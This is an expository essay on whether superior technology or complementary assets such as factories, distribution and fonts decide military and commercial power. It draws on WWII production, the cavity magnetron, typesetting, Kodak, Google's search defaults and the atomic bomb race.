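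The square law depends on aimed fire. If gunners shell an area without seeing their targets, a larger enemy force gives them more to hit, which cancels one of the two advantages of greater numbers. A force's strength is then the quality of its weapons times its numbers, so a side outnumbered three to one needs weapons only three times as good to match its enemy.

Data from real battles give the square law little support. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a study in which the law explained more than 99 percent of the variation in American troop strength on Iwo Jima, a Pacific island that the United States captured in 1945. But two rival formulas also explained more than 90 percent, and none of the basic Lanchester laws fits the Battle of Kursk, a major tank battle of 1943. In the best-fitting model of the Battle of Britain, German losses rise with the number of German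 sorties, rather than with the number of British sorties as the square law predicts (Johnson and MacKay, *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, 2011).

Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, examined 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944. The ratio of forces predicted the winner poorly. The larger force tended to suffer more casualties relative to the smaller one, the opposite of the square law's prediction, though the relationship was weak. An earlier study of battles from 1618 to 1905 had found the same. One possible reason is that commanders gather large forces to attack strong positions. Fain found that defenders in fortified positions inflicted casualties at almost three times the attackers' rate. When she used a measure of combat power that allowed for factors such as terrain, training and leadership, the stronger side did somewhat better, but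 the fit was still poor.

MacKay expects the model to fit poorly, because it describes constant slaughter without tactics, and nobody keeps good records of such battles. He mentions an analysis of many battles implying that strength grows with numbers to the power of only 0.7. In that case, a side outnumbered three to one would need weapons about 2.2 times as good (3^0.7 ≈ 2.2) to be equally strong. The Allies' overall lead in munitions was about three to one, so if the same ratio had held in battle, the Axis would have needed weapons more than twice as good even with this low exponent. German fighters were not that much better, though German soldiers may have made up some of the difference.

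### Air and sea power

Harrison's production figures count weapons as they leave the factory, but many of those weapons never reached a battle. In *How the War Was Won* (2015), Phillips O'Brien, then a historian at the University of Glasgow, argues that Allied air and sea power decided the war by destroying more than half of the Axis powers' equipment before it reached the traditional battlefield. Times Higher Education's review of the book lists his three stages of destruction: before production, during production and during deployment. Sinking a ship full of ore is an example of the first, bombing an aircraft factory of the second, and destroying a train that carries tanks to the front of the third.

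O'Brien thinks historians have overrated the big land battles. Germany lost about 350 armored vehicles in the ten fiercest days at Kursk and built more than 12,000 in 1943, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*. At that rate, German factories could replace the losses in about 11 days. In a review of *How the War Was Won*, Alexander adds that Germany's V-2 rocket program cost as much as all the armored vehicles it made during the war.

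Most of the great powers put most of their effort into aircraft and ships. *World War II*, Harrison's (2015) review of O'Brien's book, collects figures for 1943 and 1944. Air and naval weapons made up 83 percent of arms procurement in Japan, 74 percent in the United States, 65 percent in both Germany and Britain, and 33 percent in the Soviet Union.

The best evidence for O'Brien may be Germany's own output in 1944. Germany made 34,100 combat aircraft that year, slightly more than the Soviet Union and nearly three times its 1942 output. But its air force was losing 73 percent of its fighters every month, according to Alexander. About half of those losses happened outside combat, because bombing had reduced the quality of both the planes and the pilots' training. Japan had similar trouble once American submarines were sinking its imports. Between November 1942 and June 1944, its navy lost 2,754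 aircraft in combat and 5,889 in other ways.

Harrison had long argued for the importance of the Eastern front, and he concedes a good deal to O'Brien. But he points out that Germany lost 800,000 men at Stalingrad as well as 2,000 tanks, and that both sides were fighting over territory, which only infantry can occupy. He adds that a Soviet defeat would have made the war at sea and in the air far harder. He also objects on economic grounds to the search for a decisive weapon. A sensible government moves money from tanks to planes until an extra dollar does about as much good in either, and at that point neither is decisive. Alexander objects, more practically, that American B-29 bombers could not reach Japan until troops had taken the Mariana Islands.

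O'Brien's argument shows that a country's complementary assets are themselves targets. Germany still had designers and factories in late 1944, but it was losing the fuel, railways and trained pilots that made new fighters useful. The argument doesn't make production less important, since the Allies needed enormous numbers of planes and ships to do this damage.

### Time to mobilize

Production did not decide the early part of the war, and Harrison stresses that German and Japanese fighting quality came close to winning it. Until late 1941 or into 1942 both countries defeated enemies with larger combined economies, through surprise, speed and better combat organization. Harrison believes that their forces could have kept on winning throughout the war if the quantities had been equal. Even after the Allies gained the upper hand, Britain and the United States had to build up an advantage of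 about three to one before they could be sure of victory. (The atomic bomb came too late for them to count on it.)

The early Axis victories also changed the economic balance. The territories the Allies held in 1942 had produced only 1.3 times as much before the war as those the Axis held, or 1.1 times as much excluding China. France had been one of the world's richest countries, but its economy contributed little to the Allied war effort after June 1940. Germany took between 30 and 40 percent of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway.

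The table of munitions spending shows that from 1935 to 1939 Germany spent as much as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union combined. In 1940 it spent four times as much as the United States, which did not overtake it until 1942. American factories could decide the war only because other countries kept fighting in the meantime and the oceans kept German armies away. The Soviet Union had no ocean to protect it, but it had enough territory to retreat into while it moved its factories and called up more men. China also had plenty of territory and a larger GDP than the Japanese empire, but it was very poor, and its economy collapsed after Japan attacked in 1937.

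A country's production capacity therefore matters only if the country survives long enough to use it. The German and Japanese governments understood this and planned for short wars. Harrison dates the failure of Germany's plan to the Battle of Moscow in late 1941, when the Soviet Union survived the attack meant to defeat it. Germany had planned its weapons for immediate campaigns, while its opponents had put more of their effort into factories for a long war. German munitions output did not grow between 1940 and 1941. It then nearly tripled by 1944, but by then the United States alone was making two and a half times as much.

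## The cavity magnetron, invented in several countries

The cavity magnetron is the tube that produced the radio waves for the best Allied radar of the Second World War. Researchers in the Soviet Union, Japan and Britain each built one between 1936 and 1940, and engineers in Germany and the United States had patented similar designs. Only the British version changed the war, after Britain gave it away and North American factories made more than a million.

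### Why radar needed shorter waves

A radar set sends out pulses of radio waves and times the echoes. To tell where an echo came from, it needs a narrow beam, and the width of the beam depends on the wavelength and the size of the antenna:

beam width in radians ≈ wavelength / antenna width

An antenna one meter across can focus 10-centimeter waves into a beam about 6 degrees wide. British airborne radar in 1939 used 1.5-meter waves, which would have needed an antenna 15 meters across for the same beam. Aircraft had to use small antennas, whose broad beams also hit the ground. The echo from the ground hid any target farther away than the ground itself, so a crew flying at 3,000 meters could not detect a bomber more than about 3,000 meters away.

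Shorter waves were difficult to generate at high power. Mark Oliphant, a physicist at the University of Birmingham, wanted a tube that could produce about a kilowatt at a wavelength of 10 centimeters, but ordinary tubes produced only a few watts.

A magnetron has a heated rod, the cathode, inside a metal cylinder, the anode. A high voltage pulls electrons outward from the cathode, and a magnet bends their paths so that they circle the cathode. In a cavity magnetron, the anode is a copper block with several holes that open onto the central space. Electrons sweeping past the openings set up electrical oscillations in the holes, much as air blown across the top of a bottle produces a note. The size and shape of the holes largely determine the wavelength. The thick copper carries away heat, so the tube can run at high power.

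### The parallel inventions

Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen (2013), in *The Cavity Magnetron*, trace the device through several countries. The main tubes before the British one went to industry were these:

| Developers | Date | Output | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alekseev and Malyarov, Leningrad | 1936–37 | 300 watts continuous at 9 cm | Cathode burned out at higher power |
| Shigeru Nakajima and Yoji Ito, Japan | Spring 1939 | 500 watts continuous at 10 cm | Water-cooled block inside a glass tube |
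| Henri Gutton, France | Late 1939 | 1,000 watts in pulses at 16 cm | Metal segments instead of cavities, and a longer wavelength |
| John Randall and Henry Boot, Birmingham | February 21, 1940 | 400 watts continuous at 9.8 cm | Needed a running vacuum pump and a large electromagnet |

Nakajima worked for the company Nihon Musen, and his brother Ito was a naval officer. Blanchard and colleagues date the brothers' tube to April 1939, while *A Survey of the Origins and Evolution of the Microwave Circuit Devices* (Koga, 2010) dates it to May. It came at least nine months before Randall and Boot's and was slightly more powerful. When Nakajima saw an early British magnetron in a London museum in 1953, he could not at first tell it from his own.

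The evidence for Germany is less clear. Engineers at Telefunken applied for patents on cavity designs in 1935 and 1938. Redhead (2001), in *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada*, writes that nobody in Germany worked on cavity magnetrons before the war, but ARMMS's *Summary of Magnetron Development* mentions a picture, dated 1938, of a four-cavity tube by the German company Lorenz.

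Randall and Boot almost certainly knew nothing of the Soviet and Japanese tubes. The Leningrad team did not publish its results until 1940, and the Japanese navy kept its work secret.

### From Birmingham to a usable tube

Randall and Boot had closed the joints of their tube with sealing wax. In April 1940 the British navy hired the General Electric Company (GEC), a British firm separate from the American GE, to make a version that could go into an aircraft. Eric Megaw, who led the work, had been developing magnetrons for about a decade.

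The Birmingham design had a great advantage for this purpose because its copper block was also the wall of the vacuum chamber, while the Soviet and Japanese blocks sat inside a separate chamber. Air could therefore cool the British block directly, and the magnet could be smaller because its poles could be closer together.

Megaw also ran the tube in short pulses at very high voltage. This suits radar, which has to receive echoes between pulses, but it places heavy demands on the cathode. Gutton had found that an oxide-coated cathode could survive the electrons that fall back onto it. Megaw later worked out that these electrons also knocked more electrons loose, which helped the tube work. In early May 1940, days before Germany invaded France, Gutton's colleague Maurice Ponte brought samples to GEC, and Megaw put an oxide-coated cathode into the British design. Peak power reached about 10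 kilowatts by August and 100 kilowatts by September, and a Birmingham tube produced a megawatt the following May.

### The Tizard mission

Early in 1940 Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the British Air Ministry, proposed giving the United States and Canada Britain's military secrets in return for help with technology and production. According to *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age* (Brittain, 1985), the British hesitated to reveal the magnetron because German intelligence might get hold of it. But after France fell, Britain faced the combined industry of Germany and the countries it had occupied. Winston Churchill approved the mission on August 9, and most of its members sailed later that month with GEC's twelfth magnetron in a black metal box.

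The British visitors first showed the magnetron to American officials and scientists on September 19. Bell Telephone Laboratories tested it on October 6 and got about 10 to 15 kilowatts. The next day Bell's director summoned one of the visitors back to New York because an X-ray had shown eight cavities and the British drawings showed six. Megaw, reached by telephone, remembered that he had changed the design and forgotten to correct the drawings. Bell delivered its first five copies by December 2.

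A good electronics company could evidently copy the tube quickly once it had one, so secrecy was Britain's only real protection. Britain gave up secrecy because it wanted radar sets more than profit from the invention. By the end of 1941, Britain's two main manufacturers had made only 2,000 magnetrons.

The mission saved the United States time. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that the country was starting two years ahead of where it had been and was getting "infinitely more from the British than we could give them." The mission also led Canada to build a radar industry. The Canadian government had refused $105,000 for radar research in 1939, but now it paid for development and factories. By the end of the war, the radio branch of Canada's National Research Council had more staff than the rest of the council combined.

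The Americans set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that fall. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which later hired many of the Radiation Laboratory's staff, reports that the earlier lab employed 3,500 people at its peak in 1945 and spent close to $4 million a month. The Radiation Laboratory developed more than 100 radar systems, and industry built $1.5 billion worth of equipment to its designs. Redhead estimates that at least six American companies and one Canadian company made well over a million magnetrons by the end of the war. ETHW's *Oral-History:H. Guyford Stever* describes a school at MIT that trained radar users from the American army, navy and air corps.

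Britain kept sharing improvements. In September 1941, researchers at Birmingham connected alternate segments of the tube's copper block with wires, which raised efficiency from 12 percent to 55 percent in one comparison. Oliphant was in the United States at the time and passed the technique on to the Americans and Canadians, who immediately applied it to the tubes they were making.

The clearest results came at sea. German submarines sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942 but only nine in September and October 1943 combined, when aircraft with radar destroyed 25 submarines. Codebreaking, more escorts and longer-range aircraft also helped.

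### Why Japan got so little

The Army Air Forces' *A Short Survey of Japanese Radar* (1945), which American investigators compiled in Tokyo after the surrender, reports that by the fall of 1941 the Japanese navy was making 10-centimeter magnetrons good enough for ships. The navy was then only months behind the United States. Nihon Musen later built about 500 of the navy's No. 22 ship radars, which used these tubes. But Japan never got more than 5 or 6 kilowatts out of its 10-centimeter radar tubes.

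Low power was less of a handicap than it sounds. Radio waves spread out on the way to the target and again on the way back, so the strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance. The range of a radar set therefore grows only with the fourth root of its power. A 100-kilowatt tube has about 17 times the power of a 6-kilowatt one but roughly doubles the range (17^¼ ≈ 2) in an otherwise identical set.

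Weight and production were bigger problems. In 1941 Nihon Musen built an all-metal magnetron with a permanent magnet, very similar to the British design. According to Redhead, the company could not make many because it was short of magnet material and factory space. Japanese sets still needed heavy electromagnets, a particular problem in aircraft. American bombing later destroyed laboratories and much of the factory space, but the heavy raids began only in late 1944, so they can't explain why Japan was already behind.

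Japan also had trouble making good tubes. Its engineers studied 3-centimeter magnetrons from crashed American bombers but failed to copy them. Germany captured a 3-centimeter set in 1944 and was producing a copy of its magnetron by early 1945. German engineers had also quickly copied a 10-centimeter tube from a British bomber that crashed near Rotterdam in February 1943, though too late to make much difference to the war. Germany's success in copying captured tubes suggests that Japan lacked manufacturing skill rather than the design.

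The Japanese army and navy made things worse by refusing to work together. Manufacturers had to keep separate research, engineering and production departments for each service. At Nihon Musen, engineers from one side could not enter the other, and they could not watch tests of their own equipment once it was on a ship or plane. The services set up a joint committee in August 1943, but it could not get them to use the same radio signal for identifying friendly aircraft, so army radar could not tell navy planes from enemy ones. The American investigators thought this separation cut the effectiveness of Japan's few radar scientists by nearly half. That figure is a guess, but the manufacturers made the same complaint.

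There is less evidence that Japan lacked trained operators. Both services ran radar schools, and skilled operators at Kobe learned to tell aircraft from the decoy strips that American bombers dropped. The larger failure was in using the operators' reports. Japanese radar often gave an hour's warning of a bombing raid, but controllers received radar and ground observers' reports on separate displays and had almost no system for guiding fighters to the bombers.

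Germany radioed Japan the specifications for a 10-centimeter airborne radar, probably based on the British set from Rotterdam. The Japanese navy built three, which could detect a shoreline only about 20 kilometers away. The Tizard mission was more useful because it brought a working tube and people to explain it, and it came much earlier in the war. Still, Bell could make good use of a foreign design within weeks because it already had the engineers and equipment.

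### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union had two strong groups of magnetron researchers, in Leningrad and Kharkov. The Kharkov laboratory was producing 60-kilowatt pulses by 1935, according to *In the Labor People's Name* (Nosich and Kostenko, 2010). But it used an older type of magnetron, at wavelengths of 60 to 65 centimeters.

Neither tube led to a radar that the Soviet Union produced in quantity. Redhead found no sign that any Soviet radar used the Leningrad magnetron. The Kharkov group did build a radar, and *Development of the First Soviet Three-Coordinate L-Band Pulsed Radar in Kharkov* (Kostenko, Nosich and Tishchenko, 2001) considers many of its ideas well ahead of their time. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, is much more critical, noting that the set gave a target's position only every 17 seconds, too slowly to aim a gun, and could not detect anything within 6 kilometers.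 In 1941 the German advance forced the laboratory to move to Central Asia, and the set never went into serial production.

The Kharkov laboratory had a military customer in the Red Army, which paid for some of its work and ordered tubes. But secrecy kept radar researchers isolated, and politics put them in danger. Dmitry Rozhansky, who had started the Kharkov research, spent several months in prison in 1930 while interrogators tried to make him confess to inventing a device for reading Stalin's thoughts. Despite the secrecy, the Leningrad team was able to publish its design in a journal, which suggests that the military had not seen the design's value.

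Soviet industry was probably not ready to make such tubes in quantity either. According to the CIA, the Soviet Union used German specialists after the war to set up several modern vacuum-tube institutes and plants. A shortage of trained operators can't have been the main obstacle, since no centimeter-wave sets were in production for them to operate.

### Parity in the idea and in the device

By the end of February 1940, researchers in Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union had each made a cavity magnetron work in a laboratory, at similar wavelengths and with similar power. The three countries were not equally advanced in developing a usable device. By September, Britain had a tube that was powerful, light and durable enough for ships and aircraft and that a factory could make in large numbers.

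The magnetron is therefore poor evidence that countries with equal technology can end up with unequal power, if "technology" means the finished tube. It is better evidence if "technology" means the invention, because Britain needed complementary assets to turn the invention into a finished tube. Birmingham had no equipment for making sealed tubes, but GEC did, and Megaw's years of contact with French researchers brought him a better cathode at the right moment. Some of Britain's lead came from good design, though, since Randall and Boot had made the block part of the vacuum wall from the beginning.

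The United States had the opposite problem. Arthur Samuel of Bell Laboratories had applied for a patent on a four-cavity magnetron in 1934, and he was one of the Bell experts who met the British visitors on October 3, 1940. Bell had the design, the engineers and access to factories, but nobody there had turned the design into a powerful radar tube.

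## Cases in which the technology was enough

EMI and Netscape are well-known examples because they lost. People who study innovation looked for inventors that failed to profit, and these cases can show how inventors lose but not how often. Inventors that profited from a good product attract less curiosity. To find out how common each result is, researchers have to start with every company in a market, or every company that faced a new technology, and see what happened to each one.

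### Studies of many firms

The research on pioneers gives two very different impressions. *Order of Market Entry*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that companies that enter a market earlier tend to have larger shares of it. For packaged consumer goods and prescription ulcer drugs, the pattern is roughly

share of the *n*th entrant / share of the first entrant = 1/√*n*

The fourth brand therefore sells half as much as the first, and in a market with four brands the pioneer has about 36 percent. But Abel, in *First Mover or Follower Advantage in a Dynamic Market*, a City University of New York dissertation, found that in 52 product categories only four of the first entrants (7.7 percent) were still market leaders. The first entrants' average share was 4.3 percent.

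The omission of failed pioneers may explain part of the difference. A researcher who looks at the brands on sale today and calls the oldest one the pioneer will count only pioneers that survived. Neither result is much evidence about technology, because the first company to enter a market may have had a poor product.

*Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005) describes a 1989 study by Will Mitchell of whether, and how soon, established medical imaging companies entered each new branch of the industry. Companies with specialized assets were more likely to enter, and the more of these assets they had, the sooner they entered.

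In *Dual clocks*, Mitchell (1991) measured market share and survival. He argued that researchers should compare when established companies entered relative to one another, separately from the order in which all companies entered. GE, for example, entered CT scanners later than EMI but earlier than other established imaging companies. Mitchell found that the best time to enter for market share was not the best for survival.

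Newcomers can also last a long time in imaging. *An image of industry* covers all the companies that entered the modern medical imaging industry. Start-ups whose founders had used the equipment survived longer than established companies moving in from other fields, including related ones. These start-ups often entered niches that matched their founders' clinical expertise and stayed there. Imatron, the one outsider still selling CT scanners in 1986, had also found a niche, though surviving in a niche is not much reason to call a company powerful.

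Biotechnology is a better test of whether an invention can be profitable without complementary assets, because the inventors had few of them. From the 1970s, small companies learned to make drugs with genetically engineered organisms. Most of what chemists at the big drug companies knew was of little use for this. But those companies knew how to get a drug through clinical trials and government approval, and some had sales forces of about 10,000 people.

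Rothaermel (2001), in *Incumbent's Advantage Through Exploiting Complementary Assets via Interfirm Cooperation*, studied 32 large drug companies and the 889 alliances they had formed with biotechnology firms and laboratories by 1997. The number of biotechnology products a company had brought to market was more strongly related to its alliances for testing and selling partners' drugs than to its alliances for research. More alliances helped only up to a point. In his full model, the effect of *x* selling alliances depends on 0.2176*x* − 0.0042*x*², which is highest at about 26 alliances. The average company had 18.

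By the late 1990s, the established companies were marketing seven of the ten best-selling biotechnology drugs but had developed none of them. Their contracts suggest that the inventors still kept a large share of the returns. American Home Products got about 45 percent of the gross profits for helping to sell Enbrel, Immunex's drug for rheumatoid arthritis. Eli Lilly and the biotechnology firm Icos agreed to split the revenue from another drug equally. These splits are close to what the bargaining example predicts when the inventor needs the other side's asset and nobody can copy the invention. Patents protect new drugs well, so a company with no sales force could still keep about half.

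Rothaermel acknowledges that his data cover only alliances that survived, although he doubts this changed the results much. The companies with the best scientists may also have attracted the best partners, which would make the alliances look more useful than they were.

Rothaermel and Charles Hill later compared four industries, using data on established companies from 1972 to 1997. In each, a new technology had made much of these companies' technical knowledge obsolete. The researchers looked for a lasting change in two measures of profitability, return on equity and return on assets.

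| Industry | New technology | Assets needed to sell it | Established companies' returns | New alliances a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Personal computer | Generic | Fell from 1983 | 5 |
| Steel | Electric arc furnace | Generic | Fell from 1981 | 6 |
| Drugs | Biotechnology | Specialized | Rose from 1985 or 1986 | 78 |
| Telecommunications | Cell phones | Specialized | Rose from 1985 or 1988 | 53 |

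Steel is the clearest case in which newcomers with a better technology did not need the old companies' assets. An electric arc furnace melts scrap, so a steel mill that uses one does not need coke ovens or blast furnaces. Such a mill could be profitable at a tenth of the usual size, and each ton of capacity cost a tenth as much to build. Independent dealers already sold steel and were happy to sell the newcomers' steel too. In about 30 years, these "mini-mills" went from nothing to half of the American steel market, and many of the old companies went bankrupt.

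Rothaermel and Hill studied only four industries, which they chose partly because their upheavals were well documented. American steelmakers also faced a deep recession and cheap imports in the early 1980s, and the breakup of the Bell System completely changed the telephone industry. Rothaermel and Hill adjusted for economic growth and for how concentrated each industry was, but not for imports or regulation. Still, the results match what Teece's theory predicts, and in two of the four industries the newcomers' technology was enough.

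### Font libraries in the typesetting industry

In the steel and drug industries, a single big change either preserved the value of the old companies' assets or made them irrelevant. Typesetting went through three such changes, with both outcomes. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) follows the makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990. Their early machines cast lines of type from molten metal. Later machines projected letters onto photographic film, then drew them on a cathode-ray tube, and finally drew them with a laser.

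Each change required new engineering skills, which the established companies were bad at acquiring. Wu, Wan and Levinthal (2014), in *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms*, report Tripsas's finding that these companies invested at least as much as newcomers in each generation but still built worse machines. Newcomers displaced them in only one of the three transitions, according to StudySmart's study notes on Tripsas's paper, *Tripsas (1997): Unraveling the process of creative destruction*. If technology had decided the outcome, the established companies would have disappeared in the first transition.

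The established companies survived largely because of their fonts. Newspapers and advertising agencies wanted particular typefaces, and for most of this period each manufacturer's fonts worked only on its own machines. Drawing a large library took years. In Convergence's interview *New TM Professor Brings Expertise on How Firms Adapt To Technology*, Tripsas said that competitors found the libraries difficult to replicate, and that this gave the established companies time to catch up with each new technology.

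A good font library did not fully protect older companies from new competitors. Compugraphic, which started in 1960, became a major phototypesetting company by selling cheap machines, although MyFonts' *Compugraphic* describes the company's large font library as uneven in quality. Customers who could not have afforded an older company's machine may have been less particular about typefaces.

Adobe, the Xerox spin-off, ended this. Its PostScript software worked with any printer or typesetting machine that supported it, so a font no longer had to be tied to one machine. Adobe needed professional typefaces and licensed them from Mergenthaler Linotype, the oldest of the typesetting companies. Some dated from the 1800s. WhatTheyThink, a printing trade publication, treats the combination of the Macintosh, the Linotype library and PostScript in 1985 as a turning point.

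Linotype could earn money from its typefaces this way, but they no longer gave anyone a reason to buy its machines. The library had protected inferior machines for decades, but only while fonts were tied to particular machines. The typefaces also soon became easier to replace. By 1988, anyone with the right desktop software could make fonts, according to Typotheque's *New Faces*.

Kodak had a similar experience with film. It built the first digital camera in 1975, and by the early 1990s between 40 and 50 percent of its patents were in digital technology. Its film factories and arrangements with photo shops were worth much less once people looked at pictures on screens. Wu and colleagues argue that assets like these also affect what a company decides to invent. Kodak worked hard on hybrids such as the Photo CD, which stored scans of film negatives on a disc, because these kept the film business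 useful. Wu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that such a choice can be rational even when an alternative technology has better prospects. Tripsas puts more of the blame on managers' beliefs. She says Polaroid held back its digital cameras until they could produce an instant print because its managers believed that the money was in the film.

Kodak filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012. Its technology was good enough, so this is not a case of better technology winning. Competitors such as Sony also already knew how to make and sell electronics.

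### Google search

Google is a purer example, at least in its early years. When Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded it in September 1998, Yahoo, AltaVista, Excite and several others had far more users. Most search engines ranked a web page mainly by the words on it, which its owner could easily manipulate. Page and Brin's method, PageRank, also used the links between pages. In the version they published in 1998,

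score of a page = 0.15 + 0.85 × the sum of (score of each page that links to it / number of links on that page)

A page with a score of 6 that links to three others adds 0.85 × 6/3 = 1.7 to the score of each. A link from an important page adds more than one from an obscure page, and a page that links to every page adds little to each.

People could see the improvement in search results for themselves. Brin and Page reported that in November 1997 only one of the four leading commercial search engines listed its own page in the top ten results for its own name.

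Google needed few specialized assets to reach people. Any browser could open its website, and trying it took a few seconds, whereas Netscape's users had to download a large program or get it from someone else. Google ran its service on large numbers of cheap, ordinary PCs. Its ranking method was harder to match because Google kept improving it and kept the details secret. In Teece's terms, the invention was fairly hard to copy and the assets were mostly generic, and he expected the inventor to win under those conditions.

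Google got help with distribution from Yahoo, which hired it in 2000 to supply search results to its users, and from AOL, which did the same in 2002. But both companies chose Google largely because its results were better, and Google kept growing after Yahoo switched to its own search technology in 2004.

Google attracted users with its search technology, but the idea that made them so profitable came from another company. Overture had pioneered the sale of search advertising by auction, with advertisers paying for each click. Google adopted a similar system, and in 2004 it gave Yahoo, which had bought Overture, 2.7 million of its own shares to settle a patent dispute and another disagreement.

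Once Google was rich, it bought the kind of distribution it had earlier managed without. From 2005 it shared advertising revenue with Apple in return for being the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser. It made similar deals with other browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks, and developed its own browser, Chrome, and phone software, Android. The U.S. government sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in United States v. Google that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly.

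Mehta found that Google had paid more than $26 billion for default placement in 2021. In 2022 it paid Apple alone an estimated $20 billion. About half of all searches in the United States went through defaults covered by these contracts. Google handled about 90 percent of American searches in 2020 and Microsoft's Bing about 6 percent. But on Edge, Microsoft's own browser, Bing was the default and handled about 80 percent of searches.

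The difference between 6 and 80 percent exaggerates the effect of defaults, because people who dislike Microsoft's products probably avoid both Edge and Bing. Better evidence comes from Google, which estimated in 2020 that it would lose between 60 and 80 percent of its searches on Apple's mobile devices if it were no longer the default there. Google expected these users to switch to whatever search engine came with the phone, even though most of them had presumably been satisfied with Google.

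Quality also mattered. Mehta called Google's search engine the best in the industry, and it already had 80 percent of the American market in 2009. But Google had been paying Apple for four years by then, so that share doesn't cleanly measure what the product could have achieved without the payments. He also found that a search engine improves as more people use it, because it learns from their clicks. Defaults therefore helped Google keep its lead in quality as well as in market share.

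Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025. He prohibited exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, but he refused to make it sell Chrome and allowed it to keep paying for default placement. Google appealed. Google's early rise is good evidence that a better product can beat companies with far more users when switching is easy. Its later payments suggest that it did not expect quality alone to defeat an equally good rival, or at least did not want to take that risk.

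### Building the atomic bomb

Weapons production in the Second World War usually favored the country with the most factories. The atomic bomb fit this pattern at first but later became an exception. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin in December 1938 and published the result in January 1939. Within months, physicists in Germany, France, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan understood that a chain reaction might release enormous energy. All six governments funded some research on it, but only the United States built a bomb during the war.

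The obstacle to building an atomic bomb was getting the material. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It is chemically the same as the rest, so the only way to separate it is to exploit the tiny difference in weight, repeatedly. The alternative is to turn some of the uranium into plutonium in a nuclear reactor and then extract the plutonium. Both methods require enormous plants. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

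Most of the spending on the Manhattan Project, the American program, went to production. According to Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998), the project cost about $1.9 billion through the end of 1945. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee accounted for 63 percent of this and the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State for 21 percent. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4 percent.

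The Manhattan Project's cost was equal to about 2 percent of what the United States spent on munitions from 1942 to 1944, by Goldsmith's estimates. The same sum would have been 5 percent of Germany's munitions output and 14 percent of Japan's. Germany could perhaps have afforded it, since it spent huge amounts on the V-2 rocket. But in 1942 its leaders decided against building the plants needed for a bomb, because they did not expect to have one in time to affect the war. Allied bombers would also have tried to destroy anything as large as Oak Ridge.

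The countries were not really equal in technology by then, either, although they had shared the basic physics in 1939. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, worked out that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235. German physicists had no calculation as clear and convincing to show their government. They also gave up on graphite as a reactor material after a misleading measurement, which left them dependent on scarce heavy water.

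### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Its economy was then roughly a third the size of the American one, and the war had killed some 27 million of its people. Spies helped a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in detail, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy.

The Soviet Union had stolen the design of an American atomic bomb but still had to make its own plutonium, and some Americans expected this to delay it longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it was short of uranium and modern industry. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. This kind of reasoning works well for Soviet computers,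 but it failed here because the Soviet government found uranium, much of it in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and put several hundred thousand people, including many prisoners, to work on the program.

The Soviet bomb project also needed very little plutonium. A reactor makes about a gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of power. The first Soviet production reactor had a planned power of 100 megawatts, so at full power it could make enough for a bomb in about 60 days, though in practice it kept breaking down. A planned economy could manage one reactor by giving it the best engineers and first claim on every material, but it could not give thousands of office computers the same priority.

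### Why a few weapons can deter

The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied the effects of Allied bombing after the war, estimated that it would have taken 220 B-29 bombers with ordinary bombs to do what one plane did at Hiroshima. That changes what a defender has to achieve. Suppose air defenses shoot down 80 percent of attacking bombers. No air force could keep up a conventional campaign with such losses. But if ten bombers carry one atomic bomb each, the chance that at least one gets through is

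1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

and on average two do. A government that expects to lose two cities has a strong reason not to start the war.

Each extra weapon also adds less destruction. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked for Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, published the Pentagon's estimates in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). If they reached their targets in the Soviet Union, 100 one-megaton warheads would destroy 59 percent of its industry, 400 would destroy 76 percent, and 800 would destroy 77 percent. Estimated deaths kept rising, from 37 million to 74 million and then 96 million, but few leaders would accept even 37 million. Lanchester's square law does not apply to this kind of threat.

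In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that if 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy an enemy's economy, it would matter little that one side had 6,000 and the other 2,000.

### The two decades to parity

The Soviet Union nevertheless took about 20 years to reach rough strategic nuclear parity. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen estimated each side's warhead numbers in a 2010 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and the figures here are rounded.

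| Year | United States | Soviet Union | American warheads per Soviet warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 |
| 1950 | 300 | 5 | 60 |
| 1955 | 2,400 | 200 | 12 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 | 12 |
| 1962 | 25,500 | 3,300 | 8 |
| 1965 | 31,100 | 6,100 | 5 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 11,600 | 2.2 |
| 1975 | 27,500 | 19,100 | 1.4 |
| 1980 | 24,100 | 30,100 | 0.8 |

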